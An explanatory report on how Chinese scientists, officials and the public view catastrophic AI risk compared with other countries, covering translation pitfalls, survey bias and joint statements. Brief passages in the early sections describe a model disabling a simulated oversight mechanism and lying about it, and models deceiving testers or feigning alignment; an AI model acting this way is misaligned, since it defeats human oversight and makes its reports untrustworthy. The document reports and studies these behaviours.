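# Expert views and public opinion on frontier AI risk in China compared with other countries

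## What counts as frontier AI risk, and whose views are being compared?

Around 2020, some of China's most prominent computer scientists began to publicly discuss the possibility that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause society-wide disasters. Leading Western scientists had raised the same worry for years. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that, for most of that time, outsiders could not tell whether their Chinese colleagues shared it. Pollsters have found the Chinese public unusually hopeful about AI. Anyone comparing these opinions with those held elsewhere needs to know which dangers people have in mind, who is speaking, and how their opinions were recorded.

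### The kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models, though neither would count as one now. Concordia AI also counted some narrow systems as frontier AI if they were dangerous enough, such as models for bioengineering, so its tallies of Chinese "frontier safety" research include slightly more than work on general-purpose systems.

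Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world. One example is an engineered disease that kills millions, made by people who needed an AI system's help to create it. Existential risk is a subset of catastrophic risk that covers human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of power over its own future. A terrible epidemic would not be an existential disaster if the survivors could rebuild. It would be an existential disaster if AI systems ran the economy and the armed forces and people could never regain control, even if nobody had died.

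Misuse and loss of control are two recurring routes to such harm. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. In a small laboratory illustration, researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done.

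Bengio and colleagues argue that a severe loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and that people would also have to deploy them where they could do so. Experts who disagree about the danger mostly disagree about whether these three conditions will ever be met, and some think the whole scenario is implausible. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers to the report. Advising on it does not mean that either man endorses its text, but it does mean that senior Chinese scientists know this vocabulary well.

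Chinese writers use their own term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), and its opposite, 可控 ("controllable"), more loosely, so a Chinese official and a Western researcher can both warn of loss of control but be worried about different things. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference of July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. President Xi Jinping's speech at the conference contained his first known reference to 失控 as a risk specific to AI, which she thought probably meant AI systems running amok. But an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider concern with preserving human judgement and human power in an age of AI. Bengio and colleagues call a similar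 idea "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions by relying on AI too much, and they treat it separately from systems that actively evade oversight.

### One word for safety and security

A bigger problem for readers of translations is that *anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers keep apart. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a definition of the difference: safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A driverless car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has a safety problem. If a hacker takes over its brakes, it has a security problem, which then becomes a safety problem too. In Chinese, both are *anquan* risks. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the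 AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers noticed a change of priorities, but Zhao observes that both names are usually translated into Chinese the same way. He wants his colleagues to write *anbao* (安保), a word now used in phrases about guards and protection, whenever they mean security. He concedes that the old usage is too well established in laws and national standards for them to be rewritten soon.

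Party leaders have for years used a phrase that Sheehan translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". With "safe", it sounds like an instruction to engineers to build systems that do not hurt people, but with "secure" it sounds like one to the state to protect the country and keep the technology in Chinese hands. Sheehan concluded from the context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control.

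In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for, in the official English version, "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan inferred from the clause's position that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It appeared in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while AI-generated content was dealt with in a different section. However, an official explainer published afterwards covered jobs and privacy and did not explicitly refer to frontier risks.

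A third meaning, political control of content, often accompanies the other two. The title of one 2024 draft national standard uses the word *anquan* twice, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it differently each time, in "Cybersecurity Technology" and then in "Basic Safety Requirements". CSET explains in the introduction to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, that the draft mainly aims to stop AI systems from producing content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power.

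Analysts disagree about how much this should affect the interpretation of Chinese statements. In December 2024, major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge that uses *anquan* in its title and "AI safety and security" in its English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to standards, issued in March 2025, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". This is a good reason to distrust the title of a Chinese safety document, but a weaker reason to dismiss its contents, because the same document may cover both political and safety concerns. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese institutions from late 2024, describes an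 evaluation platform whose "safety and values" category tests both whether a model slanders the Party and whether it helps with cyberattacks. Readers therefore need to check which hazards a document lists.

The term 通用人工智能 is similarly ambiguous. It can mean "general-purpose AI", the kind already in use, or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A Chinese city that promises to promote general-purpose AI may therefore appear in English translation to be racing towards AGI.

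### Whose views

"What China thinks" about AI risk can refer to the views of at least seven groups, and the type and amount of evidence differ from group to group.

| Group | Main kind of evidence | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eminent scientists | Speeches, papers, signed statements | Those who speak up choose themselves |
| Working AI researchers | Surveys, usually anonymous | Low response rates; the busiest people skip them |
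| Company staff | Corporate pledges, executives' remarks | Ordinary engineers rarely appear |
| Policy advisers | Interviews, articles, conference talks | Advisers may present their own hopes as policy |
| Officials | Speeches, policy documents, official summaries of meetings | Private opinion stays out of sight |
| Students | Questionnaires, often at a few universities | Neither experts nor typical citizens |
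| General public | Opinion polls, mostly online | Who answers, and how freely |

Eminent scientists get the most attention, and their possible influence on policy is an argument for this. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that policy in China does not all come from Xi Jinping, and the commentary of intellectual leaders can offer clues to where it is going. Sheehan adds that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States. But scientists' influence tells us little about how common their opinions are. If ten people sign a statement, we cannot work out what percentage of the profession agrees with them without knowing how many others the organisers asked, or how many disagree in silence.

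Advisers' views are easy to confuse with officials' views, since the same person may advise ministers and represent China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, distinguished between the two using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They found that its leading experts appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but thought the government probably supported it more out of a wish to take part in global discussions.

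There is little evidence of what officials think beyond their published words. Xi's fullest remarks on AI before July 2026 came in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making circle, and outsiders saw only summaries, which analysts compare line by line. *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, treats the first appearance of the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" in one such summary as a sign of heightened concern, though it may just be a drafter's choice of adjective.

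Opinion within companies is even harder to determine. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer now called Z.AI, has signed international statements on frontier risk, and the company's staff worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of open models. These actions don't show what programmers at Z.AI or at less outspoken rivals believe about the risk of extinction.

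Five Chinese bodies turn up often enough in this evidence to need an introduction:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute, funded by the city and the science ministry, that builds large models and hosts meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that develops AI and publishes safety tests, among them one for help with biological and chemical weapons.
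- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI models.
- TC260 is the committee within China's national standards body that writes technical standards on cybersecurity, including those for generative AI.
- Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that tracks and advises on AI safety in China.

BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT all belong to CnAISDA. Concordia AI is outside the state, and much of what English readers know about Chinese expert opinion comes from its reports and translations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists global preparedness for catastrophic risks from frontier AI among Concordia's aims. Concordia is a careful source, but it has a reason to look for Chinese scientists who are worried, and it is unlikely to search as hard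 for those who are uninterested in the subject.

### How a survey can mislead

Surveys reach people who would never volunteer an opinion, whom signed statements miss. They correct this weakness properly only if the sample is representative, meaning that its make-up matches the population the researchers want to describe. The classic method is to draw people at random, so that everybody has a known chance of selection. With 1,000 people drawn this way, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, for the usual 95 per cent confidence level).

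Most international polls on AI use a cheaper method, the online panel. This is a pool of internet users whom a company has recruited to answer surveys, often for small rewards. Its members tend to be more urban and educated than the population. In a hypothetical country that is half urban and half rural, if 80 per cent of urban people and 60 per cent of rural people are hopeful about AI, the national figure is 70 per cent. A panel that is 90 per cent urban would show about 78 per cent, however many people answered. Pollsters can correct for this by giving each rural answer more weight, but this works only if rural people on the panel think like those who are not on it. That may not be true of views on a new technology, because people who answer surveys online are already comfortable with a good deal of technology.

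Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. "Do the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks?" prompts people to think about their jobs, their phones and their parents' doctors, while "How likely is it that AI will escape human control?" prompts them to think about science fiction films. The same person can consistently give an optimistic answer to the first and a fearful answer to the second, so headlines about optimism and fear may describe the same public. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, and a questionnaire with no "don't know" option records opinions from people who have never considered the matter. Translation can also distort results. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a respondent in Chengdu who says she is worried about AI *anquan* may be thinking of fraud or leaked personal data, in which case filing her answer under "AI safety"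 would change its meaning.

Even with these cautions, the Chinese evidence is puzzling. Several of the country's most honoured computer scientists have warned that AI could escape human control or even end humanity, yet the Chinese public is among the most optimistic about AI of any surveyed. The scientists may be a minority within their profession, in which case anonymous surveys of researchers should show it. The public may never have heard their warnings, or may have heard them and think the benefits are worth the risk. Or some respondents may be more worried than they are willing to say in a survey.

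## What have leading Chinese scientists said about catastrophic risk?

Much of the Chinese alarm about AI that foreigners quote comes from the same seven senior computer scientists. All have high standing in Chinese science, two have led large state-backed AI institutes, and another two have briefed the country's top leaders on AI. Their fears differ. Andrew Yao expects capable systems to deceive people, Zheng Nanning worries about systems that take charge of their own training, and Zhang Bo thinks engineers lost control of quite crude programs years ago. Their arguments also vary a good deal in quality.

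### Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi on extinction

Andrew Yao (姚期智), a native of Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967 and came back to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI, and his undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", has supplied staff to some of China's leading AI start-ups.

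At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

By June 2025 Yao was warning more specifically that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Deception would undermine the usual way of checking a model, which is to watch how it behaves in tests and release it if it behaves well. A model that recognised a test, and had some reason to pass it, would behave well until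 the test was over. Singer and colleagues cite reports by the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people to reach an objective or feigned agreement with human values. These reports are some evidence for part of Yao's claim, since they show that models can deceive, but they don't show that every sufficiently intelligent model will.

Yao made a stronger argument a month later. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports his view that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A programmer can prove that a good sorting algorithm will put any list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned from data. Yao is speaking from his own field, since he won his prize for the theory of computation. But the missing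 proof means only that nobody can rule out a disaster. It doesn't justify the certainty he expressed in 2024, when he said there was "absolutely no question" about humanity's elimination if people did nothing.

He proposes safety governance as the remedy, and he expects people everywhere to live better if governments get it right. At the same 2024 conference where he spoke of elimination, he also suggested that global GDP could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if AI made everyone ten times as efficient (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*).

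Yao's tone was milder when he welcomed new graduate students to his college on 28 August 2026. According to a Korean report of the speech, OhmyNews' *중국 AI 천재들의 사령탑이 신입생에게 내린 세 가지 덕목* (2026), he told them that AI had solved decades-old mathematical problems by itself in the past year and would outdo people at step-by-step improvement. He said people had to keep control of the work's direction because AI might produce ideas that nobody understands. This is closer to a worry about handing over decisions too readily than to a fear of extermination, but a dean would be unlikely to dwell on extermination at an entrance ceremony.

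Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that there was a risk, in both the short and the long term, of AI replacing humankind and causing its extinction. MIRI quotes his reason for the long-term risk, which concerns superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability: "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought that finding such reasons might take decades. In a March 2024 interview he said superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On 29 April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was still no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough.

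The ant comparison sketches how AI could harm people without hating them. People do not hate ants, but they will pour concrete over a nest to build a road. For AI to treat people this way, it would need goals of its own and the power to pursue them. Zeng assumes it would have both, and he attributes the claim that superintelligence would compete with humans for resources to "many people" rather than himself. His 2026 statement is easier to defend because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build such a system, so even someone who thinks the danger is small could accept it.

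In May 2023, Zeng also told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, why he had signed an international open letter asking developers to pause work on the largest models for six months. He said that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were all building large models while few of them discussed how to prevent harm. He thought a pause would be better than no preparation, but doubted that six months was long enough to think the risks through and guard against them. He called the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent. He also wanted every technical advance to come with an advance in ethics and safety, an idea that another Chinese scientist formulated as a "law" the following year.

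### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) wrote about machines overtaking people long before most of his colleagues did. He is a professor at Peking University and the chairman and former president of BAAI, a Beijing research institute. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, traces his views to a 2015 article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain.

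Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a superbrain. He argued that engineers could copy the brain's functions physically or in simulation, and that electronic parts were already better than neurons in some respects. Machines could also run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He thought the world would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. He mostly welcomed the prospect, since a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than humanity and help people go beyond their physical limits. But he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen" and that he might be too optimistic.

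In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures to the risks of AGI, one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. They named three sources of risk:

- "Model uninterpretability" means that people cannot see why a system does what it does, and so cannot tell whether it will do something else tomorrow.
- "Unreliability of algorithms and hardware" means that a system may fail even if its designers gave it the right purpose.
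- "Uncontrollability of consciousness" seems to mean that a system becomes aware of its situation and evades the people in charge of it.

According to the essay, the three sources roughly match a scheme that Western researchers had already worked out. The paper's remedies were to understand AI systems better, to align and control them, and to standardise their design, training and data. The list is sensible, but the authors are inconsistent about how the remedies would work. In one passage they want AGI to develop human-like consciousness, apparently meaning the ability to learn quickly from few examples, but elsewhere they say consciousness is what makes a system dangerous. They call evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. A paragraph later they call this extremely difficult and say that only a complete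 emulation of a human brain would work.

Huang's forecast for AGI has hardly changed. In 2015 he expected it in about 2045, and in 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster. Yao, by contrast, said in 2025 that AGI was arriving sooner than expected. Huang distinguishes between dangers that are immediately obvious, such as the first atomic bomb, and those that build up unnoticed, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He puts the large volume of poor machine-written text in the second group.

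Huang is least consistent about how to respond to risk. Like Zeng, he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In a mid-2025 interview he credited that letter with delaying GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, which is implausible because the company had released several other important models in the meantime. Yet in the same interview he said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences without slowing capabilities. He argued that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. The two positions could be reconciled if the purpose of a pause were to give defences time to catch up, but Huang didn't say this, and his argument against slowing capabilities would apply just as well to the pause he had supported. He has also called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development, but his own institute, BAAI, is not a major producer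 of safety research.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), by contrast, is director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does a lot of safety research. He previously spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and led AI work at the online retailer JD.com. His main complaint is that safety work lags behind capabilities work. At WAIC in July 2024 he proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that the two should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. He also suggested yellow lines, which would serve as warnings to developers, and red lines that AI should not cross.

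The law is easy to understand as a rule for dividing up attention and money, which probably explains some of its appeal. Taken literally, it has two problems. The angle of a line depends on the scale of the axes, and nobody has a unit that measures both capability and safety. Equal progress is also not enough if safety starts behind. If one could score capability at 60 and safety at 30, and both rose by 20, the gap would still be 30. To close it, safety would have to advance faster than capability for a time, along a line steeper than 45 degrees. Zhou's complaint about the imbalance therefore implies a stricter rule than the one he proposed.

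A paper that sets out the law adds a "Causal Ladder" of safety methods. The lowest rung contains methods that make a system roughly follow human wishes, such as training it on good examples. Methods on the middle rung let people inspect the system and intervene in what it does. On the top rung, the system reflects on its own conduct and keeps correcting its understanding of human values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises this sorting because it puts closely related training methods on different rungs and includes goals that nobody has yet reached, such as "scalable oversight". The ladder also deals more with remedies than with how a catastrophe would happen.

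Zhou gave more detail at WAIC in 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the conference, reports that he presented a five-level scale for AGI with safety standards for each level. A level-four system, which could outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, would need to be able to reflect on itself as it evolved. His laboratory also published a framework, written with Concordia AI, that lists dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, scheming by AI systems, and AI research that proceeds without human control. The laboratory's researchers tested 18 leading models for signs of these dangers. Concordia AI is thus reporting partly on its own work, but outsiders can check a published framework and test results more easily than a speech.

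The results are less original than Zhou's language suggests. He says developers should move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", meaning they should design safety in from the start. But the essay examined SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's showpiece for this approach, and found that its training did not obviously differ from the standard methods for leading language models.

### Zhang Bo and the control that has already gone

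Zhang Bo (张钹), a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, helped found the university's first AI group in 1978. His concern began with the weaknesses of existing systems. In his account, the first generation of AI followed explicit rules and was rigid, while the second learns from data and is fragile and hard to explain or control. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data to keep the strengths of both.

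At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave in ways their makers neither intend nor understand. He stressed harms such as biased algorithms and fraud with deepfakes (faked images, video or voices), and called these problems an immediate worry.

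Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence. Losing control can mean that a system makes errors, such as misidentifying a stop sign, or that it acts to prevent people from stopping it, such as by disabling a car's brakes so it can keep driving. Evidence of the first is not evidence of the second, and Zhang's remark at Wuzhen conflates them.

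Zhang sees a deeper conflict between intelligence and control. He argues that if people want intelligent machines, they must allow them some freedom and initiative and cannot make them obey completely. He has a point, since an assistant that does only what its instructions spell out is of limited use. But initiative in carrying out a task differs from independence in choosing one, and good employees have a lot of initiative but limited independence. Unless the two always come together, the conflict is an engineering problem rather than an unavoidable one. Zhang's practical proposals do not depend on this argument. He recommends legal limits and public scrutiny to address deliberate misuse. He also wants rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance to deal with accidents. He thinks machines more intelligent than people should face restrictions,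 and he wants countries to agree on common standards. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has some commercial reason to stress the danger.

In 2022 Zhang dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons, but other prominent Chinese experts have since raised this concern. Concordia AI reports that Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, warned at WAIC in 2025 about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

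In late 2026 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, told a conference in Hong Kong that models were close to the point where their biological abilities could do real harm. He also wanted every company with open models to take the problem seriously, according to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a report of the speech in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Tencent says its new model remains well below the level the company considers high-risk.

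### The scientists who briefed the leadership

Gao Wen (高文), another academician, gave a presentation on AI to Xi Jinping and other top leaders in 2018. In November and December 2023 he published two articles in newspapers belonging to the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that he mentioned the risk of AGI leading to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned with human intentions. This lists desirable properties more than it explains how extinction would happen. The articles matter mainly because Party officials outside computer science read such newspapers, and could see the risk of extinction raised by a scientist who had briefed their leaders on AI.

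Around the same time, Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, spoke to delegates of China's top political advisory body about the loss of control over AGI. He proposed giving machines a "heart", meaning a system of values in line with human ones. He also talked about China's competitive advantages in building AGI, so he was not calling for a halt to its development.

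Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI. Singer and colleagues count this as only the Politburo's second session on the subject. Three months later he gave a keynote speech at WAIC, and one slide dealt with safety. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it took charge of its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", in Concordia AI's translation. He added that companies and countries that rushed AI into use might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make the systems harder to explain.

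Of the seven, Zheng gives the clearest causal account. Researchers now decide what to change in each new model, and they need time to test the result. If a model makes those decisions and each version produces a better successor, the changes come faster, but the people checking them work at the same speed. Competition discourages any one developer from slowing down. This account assumes that self-improvement will keep accelerating, which might not happen if each gain is harder to find than the last, or if computing power or real-world experiments run short. Even so, Zheng identifies a specific development to watch for, which Yao's reference to a "new species" does not.

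The Politburo may have heard this argument from Zheng, but outsiders saw only an official summary of the session, and he had not spoken publicly about such risks before July. He may have talked mostly about chips and industry. The argument has since appeared in official documents. According to MIRI, the standards committee TC260 wrote in September 2026 of AI's "recursive self-improvement" and asked whether its development "may exceed human anticipation and control". The wording is strikingly similar to Zheng's, but the idea is common abroad, so the committee may have found it elsewhere.

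### How the worried experts got an institute

The scientists who warn about AI are unusually well connected. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise, although it was for his scientific work and not his warnings. In July 2025, Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. Zeng belongs to a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and he has served on the UN's advisory body on AI.

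China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, is the best evidence that such connections produce results. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own institutes, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's official one. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one the association eventually used.

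CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, were among the main figures behind it. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was its public champion. In a document presented at the event, the association asked for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In July a senior official of the state planning commission confirmed that the government had supported the association's creation, and he cited Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading Chinese idea on safety.

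This was a success for a small group, but it gave them little power. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself doesn't. One member, a body under the industry ministry with little previous connection to AI safety, may have joined to advocate for AI development. The scientists had not yet persuaded the state to make Chinese companies act on catastrophic risk, though it had agreed to let them represent China on the issue.

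### How to read a warning from China

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese scientists' public statements can be informative about their beliefs, though readers abroad sometimes dismiss such statements as evidence because the scientists cannot speak freely. Prudent people avoid contradicting the Party's line, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled on an opinion, experts have considerable freedom to speak about their own fields, so the topics they choose are some evidence of what they think.

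If this is right, it matters when each scientist spoke. China's official documents first explicitly described a future loss of control in September 2024, when an AI safety framework mentioned systems that might replicate themselves and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story carried by Prothom Alo. After that, it was safe to repeat the warning. Huang's paper, Zhang's remark at Wuzhen, Zeng's interview, Gao's articles and Yao's talk of elimination all came earlier, so they are better evidence of personal conviction than Zheng's 2025 speech. The difference is a matter of degree, because a government advisory committee had already said in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control.

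A scientist may also have private reasons to sound worried. The essay suggests that some Chinese experts, especially those who came to safety recently and have little to say about it, comment on it to join an international class of farsighted thinkers. Others may see a national advantage in speaking about it. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) presents a computer scientist's call for AI that is not a "black box" as part of a story about global competition. A commentary on the website of CISS, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, goes further, suggesting that countries now compete over the definition of AI risk. These motives don't make a warning false or even insincere, but they are reasons to check whether it is backed by money, research or some political sacrifice. Zhou can point to his laboratory's research, while Huang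 has less to show.

Readers can also mistake a scientist's use of the word "catastrophic" for a warning about catastrophic risk. In October 2026 the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau said at Tsinghua that badly managed AI could have "catastrophic consequences", particularly for the development of Chinese science and technology, according to City News Service's *Yau Mathematics and AI Lab Alliance Launched at Tsinghua University*. He was launching an alliance to build Chinese AI models for mathematics.

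Chinese scientists have discussed AI's catastrophic risks with domestic audiences. Zeng explained the pause letter to readers of a Shanghai daily, Gao wrote for Party newspapers, and Zhu addressed a domestic political body. Most of the sources behind the essay are in Chinese, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. A campaign to fool foreigners would have put them into English. This evidence contradicts the most sweeping suspicion, that the scientists say these things only for foreigners, to make China look responsible or to encourage its rivals to slow down. It also contradicts the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, who said in the US Congress in June 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel conversation about the risks.

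Emphasis seems to vary with the audience. Zeng made his starkest statements at the United Nations and to foreign politicians. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order, and in mid-2025 its website existed only in English. Diplomats everywhere adjust their message in this way. The pattern suggests that the Chinese state values the warnings partly for their effect abroad, though the scientists may still be sincere.

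Selection is a harder problem, and it affects more than Concordia AI's reports. MIRI set out to gather evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI, and the essay picked Huang, Zhou and Zhang because they were among the most vocal on the subject. Neither approach gave much reason to include an equally eminent scientist who dismisses the concern. Compilers can also make a statement sound stronger than it was. MIRI's July 2026 edition introduced a quotation from Xi by saying he had "warned that AI could escape human control", a phrase the October edition dropped. This went slightly beyond Xi's own words, which were about measures to "forestall loss of control".

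Reading more such collections cannot correct for this, since they all leave out the same people, who appear to be numerous. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *New York Times* report, says that many in China's technology world regard talk of an AI apocalypse as typically Western or as a trick to hold back Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group's concern is sincere, but describe its position as a minority one in Chinese AI policy.

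## What have Chinese and foreign experts agreed on in joint statements?

Chinese scientists have signed at least one joint text on AI risk with foreign colleagues every year since 2023. Unlike a speech, a joint text contains wording that all its signatories accepted. Because that wording is a compromise, it may be milder than some signatories' opinions and stronger than others'.

### A pause letter and a sentence about extinction

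The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. It is best known abroad for Elon Musk's signature, but signatories from China included Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) counts the letter among the forerunners of later appeals. The letter asked companies to stop work they were already doing, whereas most later joint statements ask for rules, tests and research.

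Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they proposed no policy. The organisers kept the text short to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears, and to show how many others shared those fears.

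The Chinese technology news site TechNode reported more than 370 signatories at launch, three of them Chinese: Zhang Ya-Qin (the Ya-Qin Zhang who later advised the *International AI Safety Report*) and Zhan Xianyuan, both of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi. All three were academics, whereas the Western signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An American organisation collected the signatures, so the low number of Chinese signatories may reflect whom it knew as much as what Chinese scientists thought. Singer and colleagues argue that having prominent Chinese figures sign such texts and attend international meetings helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

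### The statement before Bletchley

In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. These meetings usually end with a joint statement. The first was held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Several of the Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statement also attended the summit.

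CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The signatories described three kinds of danger. First, people could already get around developers' safety filters, and AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Second, future systems might escape human control altogether. Third, even AI that did what its makers wanted could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power. The signatories believed that together these dangers might amount to an existential risk in the coming decades.

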